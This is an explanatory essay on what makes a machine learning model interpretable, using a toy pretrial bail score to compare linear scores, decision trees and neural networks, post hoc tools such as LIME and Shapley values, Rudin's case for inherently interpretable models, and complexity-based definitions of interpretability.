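# What it means for a machine learning model to be interpretable, and how this differs from interpreting human decisions

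## What are people asking for when they ask for an interpretable model?

Interpretability, in machine learning, is the degree to which a person can understand how a model works or why it produced a particular output. Demand for it has grown as models have moved into medicine, lending and criminal justice, where people expect reasons for decisions. Researchers have not settled what the word covers. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that papers often called their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and concluded that the term stands for several distinct ideas. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the field has not agreed on where to draw the lines between interpretability, transparency and explanation, and *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) still treats the formal conditions for an interpretable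 model as an open question. The term is hard to pin down partly because people want interpretable models for different purposes.

### How models learn

A model is a function learned from data that turns inputs, such as facts about a defendant, into an output, such as a risk score. Its parameters are the numbers that fix how much each input counts. In supervised learning, the most common kind in practical use, developers collect past cases whose outcomes they know, and an algorithm searches for the parameter values that bring the model's outputs closest to those outcomes. Write x for the inputs of a case, y for its known outcome, f for the function and θ for the parameters. Training then looks for

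θ* = arg min_θ Σ L(f(x; θ), y)

where L measures the error on one case and the sum runs over all the training cases. Nothing in the formula refers to a person who might want to follow f.

A linear score multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. In *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017) built one for bail from 165,000 nonviolent cases in a large American city. They fitted a logistic regression to a third of the data, using only the defendant's age and number of missed court dates. This standard method turns a weighted sum into a probability. They then rescaled the weights to a maximum of 10 and rounded them to whole numbers, so a judge can do the sum mentally. A defendant aged 18 to 20 gets 8 points and one over 50 gets none. One missed court date adds 6 points, and four or more add 10.

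A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question, until a branch ends in an output. A random forest combines the outputs of many trees, far too many for anyone to follow at once. The one that Jung's team used for comparison had 1,000.

Neural networks consist of layers of simple units, or "neurons". Each unit combines the numbers it receives, using a weight for each connection, and passes the result to the next layer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how training adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, and how the network comes to detect patterns that no programmer specified, such as edges in the first layers of an image model and faces in later ones. A modern network can have tens of millions of parameters or more, so a person can't read them the way they could read the weights of a short score.

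A large language model is a very large neural network for text. Most use a design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the input that matter most for interpreting the rest. Developers first train the model on a huge amount of text, then refine it with narrower examples and with rewards for the answers they want. The same report calls the inner workings of such models "poorly understood". A language model can write a fluent account of why it gave an answer, so it resembles a human decision-maker more than the other kinds of model do.

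### One defendant, three decision-makers

Suppose a court has a score to help it decide whom to detain before trial. The score gives 2 points for a missed hearing, 1 for another pending charge and 1 for being under 25, and recommends detention at 3 or more. A 23-year-old defendant who has missed a hearing and has no other charge pending gets 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 points, so the score recommends detention. At 25, with the same record, he would get 2 points and the score would recommend release. Since nobody can reach 3 without the points for a missed hearing, the score is equivalent to a small decision tree. The tree recommends release for anyone who hasn't missed a hearing. For those who have, it recommends detention if another charge is pending, and otherwise only if they are under 25.

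The court also has a neural network, which takes in several dozen facts from the file and returns a 31 per cent probability that the defendant will miss court, above the court's limit of 25 per cent. A judge reads the same file, orders detention and writes that the defendant is a flight risk. All three reach the same result.

The toy score resembles instruments in use. The Public Safety Assessment, which many American judges receive when they decide on release, uses nine factors, including age at arrest, pending charges and earlier failures to appear (*A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool*, 2020). It adds up weighted factors and converts the sums into two six-level scales, one for failure to appear and one for new criminal activity. The version analysed in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) recommends release on a signature alone, without cash bail, if both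 levels are below 5. It is also realistic for the judge to work from a file. In a randomised trial in Utah, described in *Triage Score* (2026), judges made the first decision on release from papers alone, some with the assessment and some without.

### Five aims, five questions

Lipton identified five aims behind calls for interpretability: trust, causal insight, transfer to new settings, information for human decision-makers, and fairness. The bail score shows how much these aims differ. Anyone can follow its arithmetic, but that answers only some of the questions people might have.

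Trust is the vaguest of the five. If it means confidence that the score predicts well, a good record of predictions should supply it, and interpretability would add nothing. Trust may also be no more than the ease people feel with something they understand. A more useful sense is willingness to hand over control, which should depend on which defendants the score gets wrong. Say the 23-year-old missed his hearing because he was in hospital. The score adds 2 points regardless, whereas a judge who found the discharge letter in the file would probably disregard the absence. The court loses nothing by relying on the score if it is wrong only where judges are wrong too, but if it makes mistakes in cases that people get right, the court gains by keeping a judge in charge, however accurate the score is on average.

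A court administrator might want to know what causes people to miss court. The 2 points reflect only an association between missing one hearing and missing another. Shift work or a lack of transport could cause both, and if the problem is transport, a bus pass would do more good than jail. Supervised learning finds only associations. Interpreting a model can suggest a causal hypothesis, but somebody still has to test it, even if the model has only three weights and everyone can see them.

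People concerned with transfer want to know which patterns will still hold when the setting changes. If the court starts texting reminders, a hearing missed before then may no longer predict much. Using a model can also change the setting. In Lipton's example, borrowers can improve their credit scores by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which makes them no better able to repay. Defendants cannot change their age, but a prosecutor who knows that a pending charge adds a point to a defendant's score has a motive to keep one pending.

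A judge who wants information from the model may get only the word "detain". Lipton's paper gives the similar example of a PhD student who asks her adviser where to submit an article and hears only the name of one conference. The answer may be right, but the judge cannot combine it with what she knows herself. A breakdown of the points lets her discount the missed hearing because of the hospital stay. The neural network could also be informative, even with its internal workings hidden, if it came with a list of similar past defendants and what they went on to do.

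The arithmetic alone cannot show whether the score is fair. Race is not an input, but pending charges depend on whom the police arrest, so the score may carry a racial bias in policing into the detention decision. People also want to contest decisions. Lipton argues that this requires an explanation based on claims that people could disprove, and a way to revise the decision if they do. The toy score does well here, because if the court confused the defendant with another man who missed a hearing, correcting the mistake lowers his total from 3 to 1 and changes the recommendation. But inspecting the weights cannot settle whether a court should hold youth against a defendant at all.

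*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) extends the list to include confidence (information about how reliably the model works) and interactivity with the user. Mittelstadt adds questions about who designed and tested the system, who governs it, and what records an auditor would need.

### What test accuracy leaves open

Developers usually judge a model on test data, cases with known outcomes that they held back from training. The result depends only on the model's predictions and the true outcomes, so models that work very differently can perform equally well. In the bail study by Jung and colleagues, the two-factor score performed almost exactly as well as the random forest, which used 64 features. A court that looked only at performance would have no reason to prefer either. But the two models use different facts about the defendant, so he would have different things to dispute,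 and they could fail in different ways in another city.

A model can also be highly accurate without using any information about individual cases. In that study, 15 per cent of the defendants whom judges released without bail later failed to appear. A rule that predicts that all of them will appear is therefore correct for 85 per cent.

The data are also incomplete. When a judge sets bail and the defendant stays in jail, nobody finds out whether he would have come to court. Jung and colleagues estimated these outcomes from the recorded facts, assuming that those facts capture what made judges treat similar defendants differently. That assumption would fail if judges acted on something that was never recorded, though the researchers' checks suggested that their conclusions held up. They estimated that a cut-off of 10.5 points would release 84 per cent of defendants without bail instead of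 69 per cent, while failures to appear would rise only from 13.3 to 13.6 per cent. These estimates make a strong case for the rule, but they rely partly on outcomes that no one observed.

Even complete test data share the peculiarities of the training data if both come from the same source. The later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a hypothetical collection of pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A model trained on these pictures may learn to label everything orange a basketball. It will do very well on held-back pictures from that collection, but it will mislabel the fruit.

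Better measurement can close some of these gaps without any interpretation. A second county can test the score on its own cases, and an auditor can compare error rates between racial groups. The harder cases are aims that nobody knows how to express as a number, such as the legality of a hiring decision. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) argues that the need for interpretability comes from this kind of incompleteness in how a problem is stated, and accepts that a system for sorting postal codes does not need to be interpretable.

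### Causes and justifications

Someone who asks "Why did you detain him?" may want to know what caused the decision or what makes it right. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, treats interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. A justification shows why the decision is good, but need not describe how it was made.

The cause of the bail score's result is clear, since 2 + 0 + 1 reaches the threshold, but that does not justify detaining the defendant. Justifying detention would require showing how often defendants with 3 points miss court, and that a risk of that size warrants jailing someone who has not been convicted. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports a consensus that courts should avoid detention before trial unless the risks of release are sufficiently high. How high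 is a question of law and policy. The judge's stated reason, flight risk, would justify her order if the risk is real and serious enough, but the fact that she wrote it down does not establish that it influenced her.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes reasons that favour an action, reasons for which the agent acts, and reasons that explain the action. Suppose a government taxes sugary drinks, either to reduce child obesity or because some ministers own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. The health benefit favours the tax in both cases, but it is the government's reason for acting only in the first. Othello's belief that Desdemona has been unfaithful explains why he kills her, although nothing justifies the killing.

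Evidence from real bail decisions suggests that the gap matters in court. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, trained a neural network to predict which defendants judges would jail. The pixels of the mug shot alone accounted for between a quarter and nearly a half of the predictable variation in detention. Controlling for age, gender, race, skin colour and facial traits that psychologists had already studied barely reduced the face's predictive power. To find out what the network had detected, they altered mug shots to raise or lower its prediction and asked people to name the difference. Defendants who were well-groomed or had heavier faces were more likely to go free. Detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the most and least well-groomed quarters of defendants, slightly more than the 4.8-point difference between people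 arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes.

These are correlations, and Ludwig and Mullainathan leave open whether grooming itself sways judges. In their experiment, volunteers made hypothetical release decisions from criminal records and randomly altered mug shots, and they too were more likely to detain less well-groomed people. If judges respond in the same way, an untidy appearance helps cause some detentions, even though no court would accept it as a justification.

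Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues broadly that people affected by a decision should ask for justifications and leave causes to engineers. Using the example of credit scoring, he points out that nobody expects a judge to report which neurons fired, and that an applicant whom a bank has refused can do little with a table of model weights. The applicant needs the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument that connects them. This is persuasive about what the letter to the applicant should contain, but less persuasive as a safeguard, because a bank or a court can write a sound justification for a decision that it reached on other grounds. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* cites college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

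The two kinds of claim also need different checks. An appeal court tests whether the judge's order was justified by comparing her stated reason with the file and the law. Someone testing whether flight risk actually led to her decision would have to see what she decides when given the same file with a different photograph.

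## Which properties make a model transparent, and does an explanation added afterwards count?

Anyone with access to a model can inspect its parameters, which are stored numbers, whereas nobody can look inside a judge's mind to see how much a photograph influenced a decision. Inspecting the parameters may not help much, though. Lipton distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc explanation, which accounts for a decision after it has been made. He lists three properties under transparency: simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency. A model can have some of these properties without the others.

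### The whole, the parts and the training

A model is simulatable, in the strict sense, if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. The bail score easily meets this standard, because three yes-or-no inputs allow only eight possible kinds of defendant, and a judge could memorise the three kinds for whom the score recommends detention. The neural network is too large to meet it. Suppose it takes 40 facts from the file and passes them through two layers of 100 units each. It then has 14,100 connection weights, and a clerk who did one multiplication every five seconds would need almost 20 hours to score one defendant. Even after working through every step to the result of 31 per cent, she probably wouldn't understand why the network gave that figure.

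Decomposability requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive meaning. The inputs of both models meet this requirement because they are plain facts about a defendant. Each of the score's weights also makes sense as the strength of an association, but the weights between the network's layers do not correspond to anything a lawyer could name. Even a meaningful weight can mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Similarly, the 2 points for a missed hearing could shrink if the court added an input for lack of transport.

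Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, statisticians can prove that training will find a single best set of weights, even on data not yet collected, which is reassuring if the court refits its score every year. Deep networks have no such guarantee, and two training runs that start from different random numbers can produce different networks.

People often call linear models and decision trees interpretable and neural networks opaque, but Lipton argues that this depends on size as well as type. A linear score with 500 inputs takes 500 multiplications, while a network with three inputs and two hidden units takes eight. A decision tree 20 questions deep can have over a million end points, but any one defendant passes through only 20 questions. Lipton therefore allows for two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on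 the work needed for a single output. Linear models may also need heavily processed inputs to predict as well as a network does, and then they are no longer decomposable.

Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that following a single path is too weak a test of transparency. A judge who traces one defendant through 20 questions learns nothing about the other branches. If following one path were enough, a very complicated program would count as transparent if one of its paths led straight to an error message.

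### The algorithm, the code and the run

Creel divides transparency into three kinds, according to what a person might know about a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of the program's algorithm, the rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular data and hardware. She argues that each can exist without the others.

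A court that publishes how its bail score assigns points makes the algorithm public. The software might still treat a missing date of birth as age zero and add a point for youth, and only someone who understood the code would notice. Creel gives a real example from cosmology, where researchers compared two standard software packages that were supposed to compute the same function and found coding errors that the field had missed. A particular run can also go wrong when the code is correct, for example if a clerk enters another man's missed hearing for the defendant.

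The more inputs a model needs, the more likely it is that at least one of them will be wrong. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses COMPAS, a proprietary risk assessment that requires more than 130 factors and that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. If 1 per cent of entries are wrong, she points out, more than half of the forms will contain an error. For the toy score, with three entries, the figure would be about 3 per cent.

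The neural network is opaque in a different way. Engineers can have the complete code and every weight, and can record how each unit responds to the file, without being able to state the rule the network has learned. Creel concludes that they lack functional transparency, which publishing the code would not provide.

### Fitting an explanation to a finished model

People have none of Lipton's three properties. To the extent that anyone can interpret a judge, they do so through what she says afterwards. Researchers have built tools that also give accounts of a model's decisions after it makes them. One of the best known is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). LIME works on any model because it only needs to be able to run the model.

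To explain the network's 31 per cent for the 23-year-old, LIME starts by describing his file as a list of facts, each present or absent. It makes several thousand altered copies of the file, removing a random selection of facts from each, and runs the network on all of them. A copy without the missed hearing might come out at 19 per cent, and one without his steady job at 36. Each copy then gets a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from the real file. Finally, LIME fits a linear model that uses only a handful of facts, choosing its coefficients to minimise

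Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z is an altered file, f(z) is the network's output for it, g(z) is the linear model's output, and π(z) is the weight given to z based on how close it is to the original file. The coefficients of g are the explanation. For example, a missed hearing might add 11 percentage points, being under 25 might add 4, and a steady job might subtract 5. These coefficients apply only to files like this one, so a 50-year-old with a long record could get quite different ones.

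Ribeiro and his co-authors showed how such lists can be useful with a model that sorted newsgroup posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The model classified 94 per cent of held-back posts correctly, so test accuracy did not expose the problem that LIME found. The model relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group.

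The result also depends on settings LIME's user chooses, such as how quickly the weights fall off, and Lipton questions whether anyone can say which settings are correct. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that LIME's random sampling makes its explanations uncertain.

Shapley values divide the credit differently. They come from cooperative game theory, the study of how players share what they win together. Add the facts of the case one at a time, note how much the output changes when each fact joins, and average over every possible order. For fact i this gives

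φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where M is the number of facts, the sum runs over all sets S that leave out fact i, and v(S) is the output when the facts in S have their real values and the rest come from a baseline, such as an average defendant. As *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2024) explains, no other way of adding up contributions meets three conditions that its advocates consider desirable.

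To apply the method to the bail score, we can count detention as 1 and release as 0, and compare the 23-year-old with a baseline defendant who is older and has a clean record. The missed hearing adds 2 points and youth adds 1, so neither reaches the threshold of 3 alone, and whichever is added second changes the result from release to detention. Each therefore gets a Shapley value of ½, although the missed hearing adds twice as many points. If the baseline is instead a 23-year-old who has never missed a hearing, youth is the same in both cases, so the missed hearing gets a value of 1 and youth gets 0. Both explanations are correct, but a defendant who received only one would not know the other existed.

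### Faithfulness, plausibility and Rudin's argument

An explanation is plausible if it seems convincing to its audience, and faithful if it matches the process that produced the decision. The clerk's 14,100 multiplications are perfectly faithful but would not convince anyone. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful is more dangerous. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose the moves in a game and another, trained to imitate human players' explanations, put the strategy into words. That training rewards plausible explanations whether or not they are faithful.

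An explanation can match a model's outputs without describing how the model produces them. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, imagines a black box that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in her data, so a second model that uses race could reproduce many of the predictions. A defendant could then be told that the black box predicted his rearrest because he is black, even though it never used his race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with the COMPAS recidivism score, when it fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history.

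Rudin's general argument is that if an explanation were completely faithful to what the original model computes, it would equal that model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation of a real black box must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and a reader who cannot tell which cases those are has no reason to trust it in any of them. She concludes that developers should build models that are interpretable in themselves for high-stakes decisions.

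The people who build explanation tools accept Rudin's premise. Ribeiro and his colleagues wrote that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model, and settled for faithfulness near the case in question. But they dispute her conclusion, and she does infer too quickly that an incomplete explanation is wrong. "Without the missed hearing, the network would have returned 19 per cent" is an exact statement that anyone who can run the network can confirm, though it leaves out nearly everything else the network does. Her argument is stronger against a simple model that stands in for the black box across many cases, because the simple model will be false in some of them.

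Creel defends even approximate explanations. A doctor who wants to know why a system diagnosed flu can use a list such as "sneeze, headache, no fatigue", but not a full trace of the calculation. Creel counts LIME as a partial form of functional transparency, limited to one decision. She concedes that the diagnostic system never adds up a short list of symptoms, and that LIME's linear model would be of little use for detecting faults in how the system works.

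That seems about the right amount of credit, though the value of such an explanation depends on who can check it. An engineer who learns from LIME that a model relies on the word "Posting" can delete the word and see whether the prediction changes. A defendant who gets a similar list of factors in a letter cannot run the model, so if the list is wrong for his case, he will dispute the wrong fact in his appeal.

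One of Rudin's practical arguments is that a transparent score would let judges see what it leaves out. COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current charge into account, so judges have to consider that themselves, and she suspects that many do not know this. She also points to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's output but do not show how the model uses them. In one of her examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same for a single photograph of a dog.

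### Does a simple model predict worse?

Rudin's advice would do harm if interpretable models were less accurate, since in bail decisions lower accuracy means more people jailed needlessly or more missed hearings. She calls the idea that interpretability must reduce accuracy a myth, at least for data whose features already mean something. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules matched COMPAS in their rates of true and false positives and negatives. They predict arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box and explain it. Interpretable models matched the black boxes on its data, and *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) showed that a single small decision tree could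 do so too.

The theory behind these results starts from what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after the film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set collects them:

R = { f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

where L is the error on the training data, f* the best model of the kind under study and ε a small tolerance. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), by Semenova, Rudin and Parr, sets out conditions under which a large set must include simpler models. Roughly, if good models fill a large region of the possible functions, and simple functions lie close to complicated ones throughout that region, then some of the simple ones are good too.

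Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that noise enlarges the set of models that perform about equally well. Two defendants with identical files may behave differently, and no model can predict that difference from the files. A complicated model that fits such differences does worse on new cases, so developers have to use simpler models, a large share of which perform alike. Image recognition is different because an image of a chair is always an image of a chair, so extra complexity continues to improve performance. Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate computer vision and language.

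A given problem may not have a good simple model, and even when one exists, finding it can be computationally hard. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that if several very different algorithms perform about equally well, a simple model of similar accuracy may well exist. This fits the study by Jung and colleagues, in which a two-factor bail rule matched a random forest.

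Recent comparisons show that the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model varies, even on tabular data, where Rudin expects the loss to be smallest. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque combinations of models were slightly more accurate than decision trees and lists, and another study that found no direct trade-off in policy settings. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network with interpretable internal features. The network beat standard interpretable models on nearly every dataset. On two of those datasets it only matched the black boxes, so the standard interpretable models must have been less accurate than the black boxes there. On a third, it was slightly less accurate than two methods that combine many trees.

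*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets and found that models designed to be as sparse as possible took much longer to train. The extra time matters less to a court that refits a score once a year than to a company that retrains every hour.

Whether simple models are less accurate depends largely on which models count as simple. Rudin includes generalised additive models, which fit a separate curve for each input and add up the results. She suggests that Breiman saw a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy because he was thinking only of linear models and poorly optimised trees. But a judge could not work through an additive model with 30 curves in her head, even though the model is decomposable. Whether transparency requires giving up accuracy may therefore depend on which of Lipton's definitions is used.

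Rudin proposes a legal ban on black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker alternative would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule suits the evidence better because it would mean measuring the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in each case instead of arguing about it in general.

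### What feature attributions can and cannot reveal

As long as black boxes stay in use, people will explain them with feature attributions, which give each input a number. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on many of these methods, those that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if it treats each feature on its own whenever the model only adds up separate effects. SHAP, the standard way of applying Shapley values to models, and Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks, meet both conditions.

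Suppose a model predicts risk from age alone, and predicted risk rises to a peak at 22 and then falls. Defendants aged 20 and 24 both score 35 per cent, and the average score is 20 per cent. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between a defendant's score and the average, so age receives +15 points in both cases. But being a year older would raise the younger man's predicted risk and lower the older man's. The attribution correctly records that both men score above average, but it omits what either would want to know, which is how his predicted risk changes with age.

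The theorem makes this general. Suppose someone has to decide, from the attribution alone, whether a model does one thing near a given case or another, such as rise or fall with age. Let Sens and Spec be the worst-case probabilities that she is right under each of the two possibilities. For every complete and linear method,

Spec ≤ 1 − Sens

which is no better than she could do by guessing. If she is right 70 per cent of the time about models that rise, she is right at most 30 per cent of the time about some model that falls. The proof uses the fact that a flexible model can behave in any way near the case and then make up the required total far away from it. Simple linear models lack that freedom and escape the result.

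A worst case might never arise in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They then tested whether attributions could show which way to change a feature to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. LIME and other methods based only on inputs near the case sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images.

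Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, reached a more favourable view using a different test. Their idea was that someone who has a good account of what each feature does in a model should be able to work out from it what the model will predict. They read off each feature's effect, added the effects together and compared the totals with the model's outputs on new data. SHAP did best on 13 real datasets, whose features tend to depend on one another. They also proved that when features are independent, the best additive summary comes from partial dependence, which plots the model's average output as one feature varies. On some established measures of explanation quality, damaged explanations scored better than intact ones.

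The two results are compatible because a summary can reproduce the outputs for thousands of defendants and still mislead one of them about the effect of another year. Rudin's example of race also shows that reproducing a model's outputs doesn't prove that a summary is faithful to the model.

Correlated features cause a further problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no method can rank all such features in a way that is both faithful to the model and stable when developers retrain it. Suppose missed hearings and missed probation appointments nearly always go together. One training run may produce a model that relies on the hearings, and the next may produce one that relies on the appointments and predicts just as well. A faithful ranking has to change with the model, so a ranking that stays the same will be wrong about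 one of them. The paper's survey found this instability in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) adds that exact Shapley values can behave erratically as two features become nearly identical.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where two features are interchangeable. That brings reversals below 1 per cent. This is good advice for a researcher who wants to know what the data support. But a defendant's score came from one model, which the average of 25 may not describe. Because attributions can change when a model is retrained, the main reason given in his letter may have depended on a random number.

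Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on altered inputs until the answer is clear. To find out whether the network's output depends on age, the court can change only the age in the file and see whether the output changes. They calculate that, for ten features and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90 per cent of cases in which a small change matters, with no false alarms. At a thousandth of a second per run, that takes 20 seconds. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so the court could test ten facts this way but not every combination of 40.

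## Can interpretability be defined mathematically?

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) define one class of models as more interpretable than another if questions about its decisions are computationally easier to answer. They measure difficulty by how quickly the work of answering grows with the model's size, which can be proved mathematically. They wanted to know whether common beliefs, such as that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks, hold under an exact definition.

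### Three questions about a decision

To simplify the mathematics, Barceló and colleagues consider only models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. They imagine a journal whose software has rejected a paper. The editor could tell the author that the software would have accepted the paper if it had a better motivation and two fewer formulas. He could instead say that the software rejects any paper over ten pages in a font smaller than 11 points, whatever it contains, or that it accepts only one in 20 of the papers that don't cite the journal. Each reply answers a different question that can be stated formally.

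*Minimum change required* is the smallest number of inputs someone would have to flip to reverse the output. *Minimum sufficient reason* is the smallest set of input values that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are. *Counting completions* means fixing some of the inputs and counting the ways of filling in the rest that lead to a positive output.

Suppose a defendant has all three features in the bail score: a missed hearing (2 points), another pending charge (1) and an age under 25 (1). He has 4 points, and the threshold for detention is 3. Without the missed hearing, he would have 2 points and go free, so the minimum change is one feature. Removing only the pending charge or only the point for age would leave him with 3 points, and he would still be detained.

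The missed hearing alone is not a sufficient reason for detaining him, because it gives only 2 points if the other two features are absent. The pending charge and his age together are not sufficient either. The smallest sufficient reasons are the missed hearing with the pending charge, and the missed hearing with his age. These two explanations are equally short, so a court that sends him only one has to choose between them.

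If we fix only the missed hearing, the other two features can take four combinations of values. Three lead to detention and one to release. The chance of detention for a defendant who has missed a hearing depends on how common each combination is among such defendants. It is 75 per cent if, for example, half of them have a pending charge, half are under 25, and the two features are independent.

### How hard the questions are

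These answers took a minute to work out because the score has only eight possible inputs. Complexity theory studies how the number of steps grows as models get larger. A problem is solvable in polynomial time if that number grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. With a cubic method, for example, doubling the size multiplies the steps by about eight. Computer scientists usually treat polynomial-time problems as manageable.

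A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but finding one may take a search that grows exponentially. A fast method for any one of these problems would give a fast method for all of them. The standard assumption, written P ≠ NP, is that no such method exists. #P-complete problems ask how many solutions there are. They are at least as hard, because counting the solutions also shows whether any exist.

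The definition compares two classes of models, C₁ and C₂, on one question at a time. C₁ is strictly more interpretable than C₂ on that question if answering it for C₁ falls within a complexity class K₁, answering it for C₂ is at least as hard as every problem in a class K₂, and K₁ is strictly smaller than K₂.

Barceló and colleagues applied this to three classes of models. Free binary decision diagrams are decision trees whose branches may rejoin, with no feature tested twice on the same path. Perceptrons are linear scores with a threshold, like the bail score. Multilayer perceptrons are basic layered neural networks.

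| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Experts believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would stay hard even for a computer that could solve any NP-complete problem instantly. Finding a small sufficient reason for a network is this hard because it requires searching for the right set of facts and, for each candidate set, checking that no combination of values for the remaining facts would change the output. Suppose the court's network takes 40 yes-or-no facts, and someone proposes three of them as a sufficient reason. The other 37 have about 137 billion possible combinations, and at a thousandth of a second per run, trying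 them all would take more than four years. Better methods than brute force exist, but under the standard assumption none is fast for every network.

The minimum change and the smallest sufficient reason are easier to find for a linear score, because its inputs never interact. Both procedures rank the features by how strongly they push towards the actual result. The search for the minimum change flips features, strongest first, until the result changes. The search for the smallest sufficient reason keeps features in the same order until the rest can no longer change the result. For the defendant above, both start with the missed hearing.

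Neural networks never do better than the other two classes in the table, which supports the common belief that they are less interpretable. But neither trees nor linear models are always more interpretable than the other. Linear models are more interpretable if the defendant wants the shortest sufficient reason, while trees are more interpretable if he wants to know how many people with his record the model would detain. The two tie if he wants the minimum change that would alter the decision. A court comparing the interpretability of models therefore has to specify what people will want to know about its decisions.

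Some of these differences are smaller than they appear in the table. Counting is hard for a linear score only if its weights have many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, a computer can count quickly by keeping a running tally of how many combinations reach each total. The bail rule of Jung and colleagues has rounded weights, which let a judge add up the score in her head and also make counting easy. Even when the weights have many digits, a computer can quickly find a close approximation of the count for a linear score, but under standard assumptions no fast method does this for networks.

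The basic complexity classes do not distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, because the questions are already hard for networks with a few layers. Using a finer classification, Barceló and colleagues showed that finding the minimum change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. This result requires a further unproved assumption and a limit on the size of the weights.

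All these results concern the worst case in a class of models, so we can infer little from them about any one model. For example, a perceptron is a multilayer perceptron with no hidden layers, so the bail score belongs in two columns of the table. Every question about it is easy because it has only eight possible inputs. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that a worst-case analysis may not reflect how hard models are to interpret in practice. They also say they are not offering the definitive notion of interpretability, and that their comparisons depend on which questions are chosen.

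### Which defendants count?

A sufficient reason has to hold for every completion, including combinations of facts that no real defendant could have. Suppose missing a hearing is itself an offence that prosecutors always charge. Then everyone with a recent missed hearing also has a pending charge, so no one scores only the 2 points for the hearing. Among real defendants, the missed hearing always leads to detention, so it is a sufficient reason by itself. The original definition doesn't count it as one, because that definition also covers impossible defendants who recently missed a hearing but have no pending charge.

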